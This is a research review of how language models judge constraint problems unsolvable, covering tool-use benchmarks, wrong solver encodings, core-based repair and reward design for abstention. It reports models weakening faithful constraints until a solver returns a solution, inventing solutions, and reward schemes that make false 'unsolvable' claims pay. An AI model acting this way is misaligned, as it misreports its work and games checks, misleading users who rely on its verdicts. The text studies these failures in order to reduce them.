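A mistake seen in the reasoning may not have caused the wrong answer, as R1's harmless mistake about x3 shows. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tested causes directly in *TopoBench*, using solvable grid puzzles. They took the beginning of a correct solution, inserted a particular kind of mistake, and measured how often a model could still finish the puzzle.

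Committing early to a wrong path and making a move that broke a rule each lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on two types of puzzle. Broken rules had this effect even though they appeared in only 2% to 7% of the traces the researchers labelled. Repeating the same reasoning was among the most common patterns but had no measurable effect. The repetition that Sourav and Balwani found in failed traces may therefore be a sign that a model is stuck, and a prompt that only discouraged repetition might not improve the answers.

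## What changes when models can run code

Many of the mistakes in written reasoning are bookkeeping errors, such as forgetting to undo a value or overlooking a fact in a long list. A model that can run code can avoid these errors by leaving the search to a SAT solver. It then only has to state the problem correctly and report the result. In tests, code made the best models' verdicts much more reliable. But a program can stop without either finding a solution or ruling one out, and models sometimes answer UNSAT in those cases.

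### Twelve models, with and without Python

In May 2026, Pati and colleagues ran twelve models on the same 329 problems twice, once without tools and once with a Python interpreter. The problems cover 39 types, including Sudokus, tournament schedules, graph colourings and networks with prescribed properties. An exact solver found 228 problems SAT and 101 UNSAT, and the researchers dropped any problem the solver could not settle within an hour.

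In the runs with tools, a model could write a program, read its output and try again, for up to eight rounds. The interpreter included exact solver libraries such as Z3 and PySAT. Each program could run for 15 seconds by default and 60 seconds at most. A SAT answer counted as correct only with a valid solution, while an UNSAT answer needed only the right verdict.

| Model | Accuracy, no tools → tools | Verdict accuracy, no tools → tools |
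|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% → 80.9% | 79.0% → 94.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% → 77.5% | 56.8% → 90.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% → 72.9% | 67.2% → 86.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5% → 70.5% | 72.0% → 91.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% → 66.6% | 67.8% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% → 66.3% | 72.3% → 83.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% → 62.3% | 76.3% → 87.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% → 59.9% | 42.9% → 71.4% |
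| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% → 41.3% | 49.2% → 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% → 36.5% | 61.4% → 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.5% → 36.5% | 47.7% → 57.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% → 31.9% | 62.9% → 48.0% |

Running code raised accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points for the six models that the researchers count as frontier systems, and by about 20 points across all twelve. Sonnet gained the most. It had no budget for extended reasoning, and Pati and colleagues suggest that the solver did the computation that longer reasoning would otherwise have done. Code also cut GPT-5.5's average cost per problem from 28 to 15 cents and its average time from 175 to 91 seconds.

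The largest gains on UNSAT problems came on types well suited to a solver. In one type, the model must decide whether a network contains a given number of points with no links between them, and 21 of the 22 instances are UNSAT. Sonnet's score on these instances rose from 0 to 22 when it had tools. Other models gained little or nothing. On an easier set of 266 problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 71.8% when it could run code.

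Invalid solutions remained common with tools, even though a solver that answers SAT also supplies an assignment. GPT-5.5 submitted 44 with tools and 40 without. Fifteen of the 44 were graph colourings. Eight models gave the right verdict on all 22 colouring problems, but the grader accepted no more than seven of any one model's colourings. Some of these rejections may be due to formatting. In one published trace from the easier set, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a correct sequence, but the grader rejected it because the values were not labelled with their variable names. Verdict accuracy does not depend on how a solution is formatted, so it better measures whether a model can tell SAT from UNSAT.

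### Which errors the code removed

Without tools, GPT-OSS 120B gave 172 wrong verdicts. It was right on 96 of the 101 UNSAT problems (95%), and every reply contained a verdict, so it made five false SAT claims. The other 167 wrong verdicts were false UNSAT claims, which means it was wrong on 73% of the SAT problems.

Most of the other models sometimes gave no verdict, so the same calculation yields a range for them. Each cell below gives the result without tools, then with tools.

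| Model | False UNSAT claims, of 228 | False SAT claims, of 101 | UNSAT verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0–10 → 2–7 | 0–10 → 0–5 | 89–100% → 93–98% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0–9 → 5–7 | 66–75 → 18–20 | 65–100% → 92–94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0–12 → 12–17 | 0–12 → 8–13 | 76–100% → 84–88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13–18 → 21–23 | 55–60 → 16–18 | 69–76% → 78–80% |
| Grok 4.20 | 94–99 → 31–40 | 2–7 → 0–9 | 49–50% → 70–75% |
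| GPT-OSS 120B | 167 → 101–110 | 5 → 20–29 | 37% → 40–42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2–46 → 167 | 32–76 → 4 | 35–93% → 37% |

The last column depends on the mix of problems, more than two-thirds of which are SAT. If SAT and UNSAT problems were equally common, 84% to 87% of Grok's UNSAT verdicts with tools would be right.

Running code greatly reduced the most common type of error for four of these models. Without it, Sonnet and Flash-Lite had erred mostly by claiming solutions that did not exist, and Grok and GPT-OSS by claiming that solvable problems had no solution. Llama usually answered SAT without tools, but with tools it wrongly answered UNSAT on 73% of the SAT problems. Its accuracy rose from 8.5% to 31.9%, only slightly above the 30.7% that a program would have scored by always answering UNSAT, and 97 of its 105 correct answers were UNSAT verdicts. Llama wrote only 278 programs for 329 problems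 but submitted an answer every time. It may often have run one program, or none, and treated the lack of a solution as proof that none existed.

With tools, GPT-OSS's accuracy fell by three points, but it made at least 57 fewer false UNSAT claims. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with higher accuracy but worse UNSAT verdicts. A change in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether code made a model's UNSAT verdicts more reliable.

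Error counts can also mislead when the number of verdicts changes. Claude Opus 4.7 gave 12 wrong verdicts without tools and 25 with them. But with tools, the number of replies that hit the token limit fell from 128 to four, so the number of problems on which it reached a verdict rose from 199 to 324. The share of wrong verdicts rose only from 6.0% to 7.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the number of right verdicts rose from 187 to 299. The additional problems were probably also harder, since Opus had run out of tokens on most of them without tools.

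DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the opposite result. It reached a verdict on only 181 problems with tools, compared with 251 without them. Its wrong verdicts fell from 49 to 24, and its right verdicts fell from 202 to 157.

### When an empty result supports an UNSAT verdict

A program's output justifies an UNSAT verdict only under certain conditions.

| What the program did | What a model can conclude |
|---|---|
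| Found a solution that passes every check | SAT |
| Finished a complete search without finding a solution | UNSAT, if the program states the problem correctly |
| Finished a random or limited search without finding a solution | nothing certain |
| Ran out of time or crashed | nothing |

The condition in the second row matters because a solver's result applies only to the problem it is given. A model may mistranslate the problem, or it may work out part of the answer in prose and write that into the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) aims to detect the second behavior.

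The cases in the last two rows are easy to confuse with the one in the second, because all three may print the same output. Z3, for example, can return "sat", "unsat" or "unknown". If a program prints "no solution" for any result other than "sat", a timeout looks like a proof. A backtracking search that the model has limited to a certain number of steps may also return an empty result, as a complete search would if there were no solution.

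Two of the traces that Pati and colleagues published show why the difference matters. In the first, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to place ten marks on a ten-by-ten grid, one in each row and column, so that the arrow from one mark to another was different for every pair. It first tested two arrangements that it had apparently tried to recall. Both are invalid because each repeats an arrow between neighbouring columns. The model then wrote a backtracking search and found a valid arrangement, so answering UNSAT after the two failures would have been wrong.

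In the second trace, the same model had to arrange two copies each of the numbers 1 to 6 in a row of 12, with one position between the 1s, two between the 2s, and so on. Its first program tried every placement of every number and found no arrangement. The model then recalled a theorem about which sizes are possible, wrote two more programs, one of which failed to run, and answered UNSAT. The answer was correct, and the first program's search supports it.

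A short argument confirms that no arrangement exists. The positions 1 to 12 add up to 78. If the first copy of a number *v* is at position *p*, the second is at *p* + *v* + 1, so the two positions add up to 2*p* + *v* + 1. Over all six numbers, the *v* + 1 terms add up to 27 and the 2*p* terms add up to an even number, so the total must be odd, but 78 is even. An argument like this is much more useful to a reader than a report that the program found nothing, because anyone can check it by hand.

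Opus's results suggest where some of the false UNSAT claims came from, though none of the four published traces contains one. With tools, Opus failed to answer SAT on 17 of the SAT problems, and 11 of these belong to two types that have no UNSAT instances. In one type, the task is to find a sequence of +1s and −1s that has little overlap with shifted copies of itself. In the other, it is to number the points in a network so that no two links have the same difference between their ends. Only five of Opus's runs with tools ended without a verdict, so at least six of those 11 failures were false UNSAT claims. Solutions to such problems can be hard to find, and an unfinished search would explain the errors, though a faulty program could also have caused them.

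Time limits don't seem to explain most of the failures. Accuracy with tools was roughly the same on problems that took a long time for the solver that established the true verdicts as on those it solved quickly (correlation −0.14). Some searches, however, could not have finished in the time allowed. The solver took 2.5 seconds on the median problem but more than ten minutes on the hardest 1%, while a model's program could run for at most one minute, and eight programs for at most eight minutes in total.

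### What happens when the rounds run out

Pati and colleagues estimated the effect of a tighter budget from the recorded runs by counting only answers that arrived within a given number of rounds.

| Model | 8 rounds | 4 rounds | 2 rounds | 1 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 63.2% | 41.0% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 59.3% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 70.5% | 33.7% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
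| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.3% | 28.0% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 1.5% |

Cutting the limit from eight rounds to four lowered Sonnet's score by 37 points and GPT-5.5's by 18. Most correct answers evidently took several attempts at writing and repairing a program. The method probably exaggerates the loss, since the models did not know how many rounds they had, and a model that knew it had only four might have explored less. It also counts every answer given after the fourth round as a failure, so it can't show whether a model with fewer rounds would have abstained or made a false UNSAT claim.

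The answer format made false claims more likely. It allowed only "true" or "false", and the prompt defined "false" to mean that a solution is "mathematically impossible". A model that had not finished its search had no valid way to report that. It could either guess or fail to give a usable answer, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in 57 runs that reached the limit.

If a model never submitted an answer, the evaluator looked for one in its last message. This happened in 114 of Sonnet's runs, and 56 of those answers were right, compared with 19 of 180 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers do not report how many of the wrong answers were false UNSAT verdicts.

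The test's error rates may not apply well elsewhere, for several reasons. A problem was included only if at least one of the six frontier models had failed it, which makes those models look worse than they would on an ordinary selection of problems. This filter also favours problems with unclear wording or grading faults, which could be another reason for the rejected graph colourings. Four of the 39 problem types account for 76 of the 101 UNSAT problems, so the detection rates mostly reflect how well models handle those four types.

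The researchers' 16,384-token limit also affects the comparison between runs with and without tools. Without tools, it cut off 163 of Kimi K2.6's replies and 55 of GPT-5.5's, so some of the apparent benefit of running code may come from needing fewer tokens. The limit does not seem to have applied equally to every model, because Qwen3.6-Plus averaged about 52,000 tokens per problem and lost only one reply to it. The newest of the twelve models date from April 2026, and the strongest models released since then probably have lower error rates.

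### Matching problems with code

Hosseini and colleagues gave three models the strict-core and super-stability problems from the earlier housing and matching tests again, this time with code execution and a 20-minute limit. They also examined the code, so their results show more directly how a model's choice of program affects its verdicts. GPT-5.2 also received instances with 50 agents. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers on SAT instances, then on UNSAT instances.

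| Problem and size | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core, 10 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 10 / 0 |
| Strict core, 30 | 90 / 70 | 0 / 70 | 10 / 0 |
| Strict core, 50 | 100 / 30 | not tested | not tested |
| Super-stability, 10 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 20 / 70 |
| Super-stability, 30 | 90 / 90 | 30 / 100 | 0 / 60 |
| Super-stability, 50 | 0 / 10 | not tested | not tested |

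Every figure comes from ten instances, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of about 70%. Still, some of the improvements are too large to be chance. Without code, GPT-5.2 found none of the super-stable matchings at size 30 when the prompt offered a "no solution" answer. With code, it found nine out of ten and recognised nine of the ten UNSAT instances.

At size 10, GPT-5.2 and Claude typically wrote a program that ran a standard algorithm and checked the result. If the check failed, the program tried every possible allocation or matching and reported that no solution existed only if all of them failed. Because this search is complete, its UNSAT verdicts can be trusted. At size 30 there are too many candidates to try them all, so the models had to find another method.

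For the strict core, GPT-5.2 usually repeated the standard trading procedure, breaking ties at random, until an allocation passed the check. This solved all ten SAT instances at size 50. But the loop never ends on its own if no solution exists, and most of the UNSAT instances at that size timed out.

Claude used a similar random method for super-stable matchings at size 30, but its programs gave up after many failed attempts and reported that there was no solution. It was right on all ten UNSAT instances but solved only three of the ten SAT ones. If all seven failures were false UNSAT claims, only 59% of its UNSAT verdicts were right. Its perfect score on the UNSAT instances does not show that the programs proved anything, because a program that reports no solution whenever its search fails can get those instances right without a proof.

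Gemini's programs rarely checked their results. On the strict core, they returned whatever the trading procedure produced, so they never recognised an UNSAT instance. On super-stability at size 30, they often reported that no matching existed, whether or not one did.

A program can also use a complete algorithm and still give wrong answers because of a bug. For super-stable matchings at size 50, GPT-5.2 chose an algorithm that can quickly determine whether a solution exists, but it left out the step that cancels all of a person's provisional matches when they hold several at once. Without that step, the program reported that solvable instances had no solution. Hosseini and colleagues state in one place that this happened on every instance of that size, and in another that few runs finished. The second account fits the scores better, since a program that always answered "no solution" would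 have been right on all ten UNSAT instances, but GPT-5.2 was right on one.

Fast exact algorithms exist for these problems, but the models mostly used exhaustive or random search. A user who can read the code should therefore check which method it uses before trusting an UNSAT verdict. It is also worth testing the program on an instance of similar size with a known solution, because if it reports "no solution" there, it is unreliable.

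Running code did not help models with questions that leave out information. When the stated preferences did not determine which of two bundles of items a person would prefer, the models wrote an assumption into the program and returned a definite answer every time. The program ran correctly, but the assumption made it solve a different problem from the one the user had posed.

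## False "no solution" results from wrong encodings

When a sound solver returns UNSAT, the program it received has no solution, but even a certificate doesn't show that the program matches the user's problem. If a language model writes the encoding, which translates the problem from words into constraints, one wrong line can make a solvable problem look impossible. The program still runs normally, and the solver's answer is correct for that program.

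The effect of a mistake depends on how the solutions the encoding allows differ from those the text allows. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to classify errors in solver programs that models write.

| Mistake | Effect on the allowed solutions | If the solver reports UNSAT | If the solver returns a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra constraint | can only remove some | may be a false UNSAT claim | the solution is valid |
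| Missing constraint | can only add some | the verdict is correct | the solution may be invalid |
| Altered constraint | can remove some and add others | may be a false UNSAT claim | the solution may be invalid |

A missing constraint can't cause a false UNSAT claim, because if no candidate meets every constraint in a subset, none meets the full set. Anyone checking an UNSAT claim can therefore ignore missing constraints and look for ones that the text doesn't support.

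### Three talks and an invented rule

Suppose an organiser has to put three talks, A, B and C, into slots 1 to 3. A must come before B, and C must not be first. Two of the six possible orders work, as the first two rule columns show:

| Order | A before B | C not first | C directly before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| A, C, B | yes | yes | no |
| B, A, C | no | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
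| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| C, B, A | no | no | no |

Suppose the model adds the rule in the last column, which the organiser never stated. Only two orders obey it, and each breaks one of the real rules. The solver correctly returns UNSAT for this program, and the model then reports that no order works, although A, B, C satisfies all the real rules.

Other mistakes are easier to catch. If the model omits the rule that C must not be first, the solver may return C, A, B, and the organiser can see the error. If the model reverses the other rule and puts B before A, the solver returns an invalid order, but the verdict is still SAT.

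A minimal unsatisfiable core can expose the invented rule. The simplest way to find one is to remove the constraints one at a time, running the solver after each removal and restoring a constraint only if the remaining ones become solvable without it.

| Constraint removed | Result for the rest | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| no two talks share a slot | UNSAT | leave out |
| A before B | SAT, for example B, C, A | put back |
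| C not first | SAT, for example C, A, B | put back |
| C directly before A | SAT, for example A, B, C | put back |

The first removal makes no difference because the other three rules already conflict. C can't be earlier than slot 2, so A can't be earlier than slot 3, and B would need a slot 4. These three rules form the core, but only two of them are in the organiser's request.

This check works in general because if every constraint in a core followed from the text, the text would have no solution. So when an UNSAT verdict is false, every core contains a constraint that the text doesn't support, unless the error is in the data or in the values that the variables can take. In a timetable with hundreds of constraints, a reader may need to compare only a handful with the text.

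The core doesn't identify which of its constraints is wrong. Removing any one of the three makes the program solvable, but removing either real rule allows an order that the organiser ruled out. Automatic repair can relax the wrong constraint. According to *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025), commercial solvers can restore feasibility by allowing constraint violations but penalising them to keep them small. In the example, C, A, B breaks the real rule about C by one slot, while A, C, B breaks the invented rule by two slots and A, B, C breaks it by three. The smallest repair therefore keeps the invented rule and breaks a real one.

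A core can also look faithful to the problem when the encoding is wrong. In Python, `range(1, 3)` contains only 1 and 2, so a model that uses it for the slots leaves out slot 3. Three talks can't fit into two slots without sharing, so the program is UNSAT. If the deletion procedure tests only the rules and treats the list of slots as fixed, the core is the single rule that no two talks share a slot. That rule is correct, so the core seems to confirm that no order exists.

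Operations researchers call a minimal core an irreducible infeasible subsystem. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes a widely used solver, counts limits on the variables as part of the subsystem, so such a tool could also report that the program allows no slot after 2. It also warns that a problem can have many such subsystems and that the one a tool finds may not be the smallest. If a model has invented two rules, the first core may contain only one, so the user has to look for another core after each repair.

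### How often encodings rule out every solution

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, though the models they tested are old. Six Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each wrote a mathematical formulation and a solver program for 3,034 optimisation problems. The researchers recovered a usable formulation from 15,724 of the 18,204 replies, using the program where the written mathematics was unusable. Of these, 1,717 (11%) had no solution.

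The benchmarks' reference answers list only two of the 3,034 problems as infeasible. With six models, those two could account for at most 12 of the 1,717 "no solution" results, so nearly all of the others were wrong. Some errors may have arisen when the researchers' system converted the written mathematics into an exact form. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

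The same study compared each reply's written mathematical model with its code. Among the 951 pairs that the researchers could compare completely, the code added at least one constraint in 546 and omitted at least one in 415. Only 256 pairs had no difference in constraints, so 266 must have had both additions and omissions.

The 57% with an added restriction is a share of 951 pairs that appear to come from 1,905 the researchers had already proved inconsistent. Another 7,867 pairs matched exactly, so 57% is not a general error rate. A restriction that appears only in the code may also be correct. In one problem about tour packages, the code included a capacity limit from the text that the written model had left out. Both versions omitted two minimum quality requirements, so in both the cheapest plan was to buy no packages, at a cost of zero.

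A correct final answer doesn't prove that the encoding is faithful. In a problem about toy production, the mathematical formulation required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. Both gave the correct maximum profit of 623, because the best plan was to make 89 trains and no planes or boats. If the customer had also ordered one plane and no boats, the mathematical formulation would have had a solution, but the code would have returned UNSAT.

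### Rules that models invent

Wang and colleagues examined programs by GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 for 100 kinds of combinatorial problem. Their results include a category called "UNSAT". In most of these cases, the program returned a solution, but the reference model became unsatisfiable when the evaluator fixed the model's variables to that solution. The program had therefore given a wrong solution to a solvable instance, rather than claiming that no solution exists.

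When a program's own constraints can't all be satisfied, the result falls into a separate category, "no solution", which also includes crashes and timeouts. Timeouts made up the overwhelming majority of that category in the logs. The study therefore doesn't give a false-UNSAT rate, but its code excerpts show how models' programs exclude valid solutions.

| Problem | What the text allowed | What the code required |
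|---|---|---|
| Buying goods in several towns | skipping towns where nothing is bought | a round trip through every town |
| Finding a route with limited fuel | moves that use no fuel | every move to use some fuel |
| Choosing bus drivers' shifts | more shifts than a given lower bound | exactly the lower bound |

GPT-5.3-Codex made all three mistakes, and DeepSeek-V3.2 also made the first. Wang and colleagues think the models recognised the first problem as related to the travelling salesman problem and imposed the familiar rule before taking in the details. Such a rule eliminates every solution in some instances but not in others. For example, if one town lies at the end of a dead-end road, no round trip can visit every town exactly once, but a tour that skips that town may exist.

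In the shift problem, a request for efficiency led to false UNSAT claims. The task was to cover all the work with as few shifts as possible, and the input included a lower bound on the number. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex had the solver search for the minimum. When also told to be efficient, the model treated the lower bound as achievable and required exactly that many shifts. This made most instances infeasible, and accuracy fell from 75% to 8.3%.

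In another problem, about printing with the fewest pressings, the same model added an unproved limit on how many extra copies of each item the plan could produce. Its program tried different numbers of pressings and used the solver to check whether a plan existed for each. Because of the added limit, the solver returned "no solution" at the true minimum, and the program moved on to a larger number. Accuracy fell from 100% to 43%. The user saw only a plan with too many pressings, not the false "no solution" result inside the program.

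Extra constraints are sometimes valid. If the colours in a map-colouring problem are interchangeable, a program can fix one region as red without changing whether a colouring exists, which saves the solver from trying equivalent colourings. But if the problem forbids red for that region, the same shortcut makes the program UNSAT. Wang and colleagues found that one family of such shortcuts lowered accuracy on 33% to 46% of the problems where models used it in the modelling language MiniZinc. These shortcuts are valid only when the values are interchangeable, which the models rarely checked.

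### Showing the model which constraints conflict

A core identifies the constraints worth rereading, so it could help a model repair its own encoding. Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, tested this on 77 problems, including map colouring, seating plans, timetables and duty rosters. Of these, 14 were infeasible. Two open models, gemma4:31b and deepseek-v3.2, translated each problem into constraints, and a solver ran the result. If the solver reported UNSAT, a program found a core by deletion and sent it to the model, which had up to three attempts to repair the encoding.

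In one case, the first encoding of a roster for six workers and five days was unsatisfiable. The core contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and the shift limit for each of the six workers. The model had encoded the staffing requirement too strictly. It relaxed the requirement after rereading the text, and the next run produced a valid roster.

The model gemma4:31b correctly encoded every problem outside scheduling. All 12 scheduling problems failed on the first attempt, and feedback with cores fixed four of them. These problems require the model to count how many people cover each shift and how many shifts each person works, and it often wrote those counts incorrectly. Sarkar notes that a different prompt or a worked example might have helped.

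| Method with gemma4:31b | Correct, of 77 |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 57 |
| Written reasoning, no solver | 76 |
| Solver, no repair | 65 |
| Solver, repair with the bare error message | 68 |
| Solver, repair with a core | 69 |

The model did best, at 98.7%, when it reasoned in writing without a solver. Its only failure was an invalid colouring of a 90-node network, so it identified all 14 infeasible problems and never labelled a solvable one impossible. For this model, translating the problems for the solver introduced more errors than the solver prevented. But most of the problems were small, and written reasoning doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct.

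Repair with a core solved one more problem than repair with the bare message, a negligible difference. The benefit appeared on the 14 infeasible problems with deepseek-v3.2, which Sarkar describes as the weaker model. The next table shows how many of those problems each model answered with an invented solution.

| Model | Direct answer | Repair with the bare message | Repair with a core |
|---|---|---|---|
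| gemma4:31b | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

Cores reduced deepseek-v3.2's rate of invented solutions from 79% to 7%. But the model had invented none when it answered directly, so the repair loop with the bare message had caused the errors that cores mostly removed. One of the 14 problems was to three-colour four regions that all border each other, which is impossible. When the bare message reported only that the solver had found no answer, the model weakened the colouring rule until the solver returned a result in which two neighbouring regions had the same colour. When the feedback named the rule, the model kept it, and the system correctly reported that no colouring existed.

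The core may not account for all of the improvement. The feedback that contained it also included an instruction to leave the constraints unchanged if the problem was genuinely infeasible, and the bare message did not. In the earlier matching tests, a sentence offering a "no solution" answer was enough to change how often models gave one. In the colouring example, the core contained only the rule that neighbours must differ, so it can't have given the model much information about where the conflict was. A fair test would add the same instruction to the bare message.

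The sample is also small. One invented solution in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 34%, and 11 in 14 is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 95%. The difference is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single model.

### When every UNSAT result looks like a bug

Deepseek-v3.2's behaviour shows the opposite danger to an invented rule, which is that a model may change a faithful encoding. A system gives the model a reason to do this if it treats every UNSAT result as a sign of a bad encoding.

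*ORPilot*, a tool that turns business problems into optimisation programs, assumes that an infeasible result comes from a mistake in the program. As it does after a crash, it asks the language model to revise the program and runs it again, up to a set number of times (Xie, 2026). This is sensible if the language model has made a mistake, but Xie calls it counterproductive when the user's requirements conflict. Suppose a company's factories can't produce enough to meet its customers' minimum orders. Xie expects the tool to waste its remaining attempts and then fail, because "no reformulation of the model will yield a feasible solution".

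That is true only of faithful reformulations. A model can also get a solution by deleting the minimum orders, just as deepseek-v3.2 weakened the colouring rule. *ORPilot* would then accept the result, because it never checks an optimal solution against the user's requirements. The company would receive a production plan that left some customers without their orders, and it would not learn that its capacity was too small.

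Xie proposes that the tool first decide whether the infeasibility comes from the formulation or the problem itself, and retry only if it comes from the formulation. Otherwise, the tool would find a minimal core and explain it in ordinary language, for example by saying which week's capacity conflicts with which minimum demand. *OptiChat* (2025) already uses cores to explain infeasible optimisation models to people who didn't build them.

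Restoring feasibility is also a poor measure of whether a repair is correct. *OptiRepair* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) inserted errors into supply chain models and asked 22 language models to fix them with the help of cores. On average, the language models made only 27.6% of the infeasible supply chain models solvable again, and about a quarter of those repairs failed further checks based on inventory theory. For instance, relaxing a capacity limit can produce a solution in which a warehouse orders ten times what it can physically handle.

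Every supply chain model in this test had a solution before the researchers inserted an error, so any infeasibility came from that error. A system that never accepted an UNSAT result would not be penalized on such a test, but it would be dangerous for a user whose requirements actually conflict.

Asking a model to review its own encoding carries a similar risk. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, found that self-review broke 11.8% of encodings that had been correct, while their own system, DRAGO, broke 1.3%. When a MiniZinc program is UNSAT, DRAGO removes blocks of constraints to locate the conflict, then asks the model for a specific repair. It keeps the repair only if its automatic checks find fewer errors than before. A repair that changes the verdict also needs independent evidence, so weakening a constraint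 until the solver returns a solution is not enough.

The evaluators' encodings can be wrong too. Vaccarino and colleagues found that 3,086 problems in Planetarium, a collection of planning tasks, had descriptions that did not match their reference encodings. These problems made up half of a test set about robots painting floor tiles. A model that translated those descriptions faithfully would be marked wrong.

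## Training models to report that no solution exists

Some of the errors described in earlier sections may come from how developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Suppose a correct Sudoku grid scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and a model gets three of its 12 answers to a solvable puzzle right. The average is 0.25, so training favours the correct grids and discourages wrong grids and "no solution" equally. If every training problem has a solution, "no solution" always scores 0, and the model could learn to assume that every problem has one.

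Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a related effect in four small open models. They trained each one on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all with answers, and told it to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. They then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. This raised the model's rate to 85% but lowered its accuracy on school mathematics by five points.

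Most of these unanswerable problems omit a fact or state one vaguely, so they resemble the nurses' roster in the first section more than an UNSAT instance. A model that answers "I don't know" is also abstaining, not claiming that no solution exists. In a manual check, about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable, so training probably sometimes rewarded the model for giving up on a problem that had an answer. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses the same data to train a model to decline to answer and then say what is missing, which is more useful to someone who has asked an incomplete question.

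### How UnsolvableRL rewards each answer

For finite puzzles, Peng and colleagues developed a method called UnsolvableRL, which gives the model two ways to decline. It can answer "unsolvable" if it believes that no solution exists, or "beyond my capabilities" if it is still confused after long reasoning. The training set contains 348 solvable and 289 unsolvable problems, mostly puzzles. The model writes 12 answers to each problem, and a program rewards them as follows:

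| Answer | Solvable problem | Unsolvable problem |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | +1 | cannot occur |
| Wrong solution | 0 | 0 |
| "Unsolvable" | −0.5 | +1 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | λ(τ − β) | λ(τ − β) |

Here β is the share of the 12 answers that are correct, and τ is a threshold that rises from 0.4 towards 1 during training. The constant λ sets the size of the reward, but the paper does not give its value. Abstaining earns a positive reward only when β is below τ.

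Take a solvable problem early in training, with τ = 0.4 and, for illustration, λ = 1. If three of the 12 answers are correct, β is 0.25 and each abstention earns 0.15. The group's average reward is then 0.19.

| Answer | Number | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3 | 1 | +0.81 |
| Wrong solution | 5 | 0 | −0.19 |
| "Unsolvable" | 2 | −0.5 | −0.69 |
| "Beyond my capabilities" | 2 | 0.15 | −0.04 |

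Training strongly discourages the two false UNSAT claims and has little effect on abstention. By the end of the main training run, τ reaches 0.88, so an abstention in the same group would earn 0.63, well above average. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) instead uses fixed rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.6 and a correct answer earns 1, answering has the higher expected reward only when the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

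With a penalty of 0.5 for false "unsolvable" claims, a weak model can earn more by answering "unsolvable" than by attempting a solution, even when the problem is more likely than not to have one. Suppose the model would solve one in ten solvable problems, and the chance that this problem is unsolvable is *p*. Answering "unsolvable" earns *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average, while attempting a solution earns 0.1(1 − *p*), so "unsolvable" earns more once *p* exceeds 0.375. Raising that threshold to 0.9 would require a penalty of 8.9.

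Peng and colleagues tried penalties of 1 and 2 in short runs. The larger one lowered detection from 75.8% to 69.4% and raised accuracy on solvable problems by less than a percentage point, so they kept the penalty at 0.5. But they compared the penalties by the average of these two scores, which doesn't distinguish a false UNSAT claim from a wrong solution.

### What the training changed

After UnsolvableRL training, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%. Its accuracy on solvable problems rose from 43.4% to 69.4%, so the trained model wrongly reported no solution for at most 30.6% of them, and possibly far fewer.

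The published abstention rates give a tighter limit on false UNSAT claims for Hamiltonian cycles, the round trips from the earlier puzzle tests. The trained model answered correctly or abstained 94.6% of the time. If all its other replies were false UNSAT claims, it made them on at most about 11% of the solvable networks. On hard mazes, it never abstained, even though it failed to solve about a third of the solvable ones.

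To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers trained versions without the unsolvable problems or without the penalty. Each cell gives accuracy on solvable problems, then the detection rate, both after 120 training steps.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% / 38.8% | 23.0% / 41.7% | 15.9% / 34.6% |
| Solvable problems, no penalty | 57.7% / 62.6% | 22.2% / 68.8% | 39.6% / 4.1% |
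| Solvable problems, penalty | 65.2% / 44.4% | 26.5% / 4.2% | not reported |
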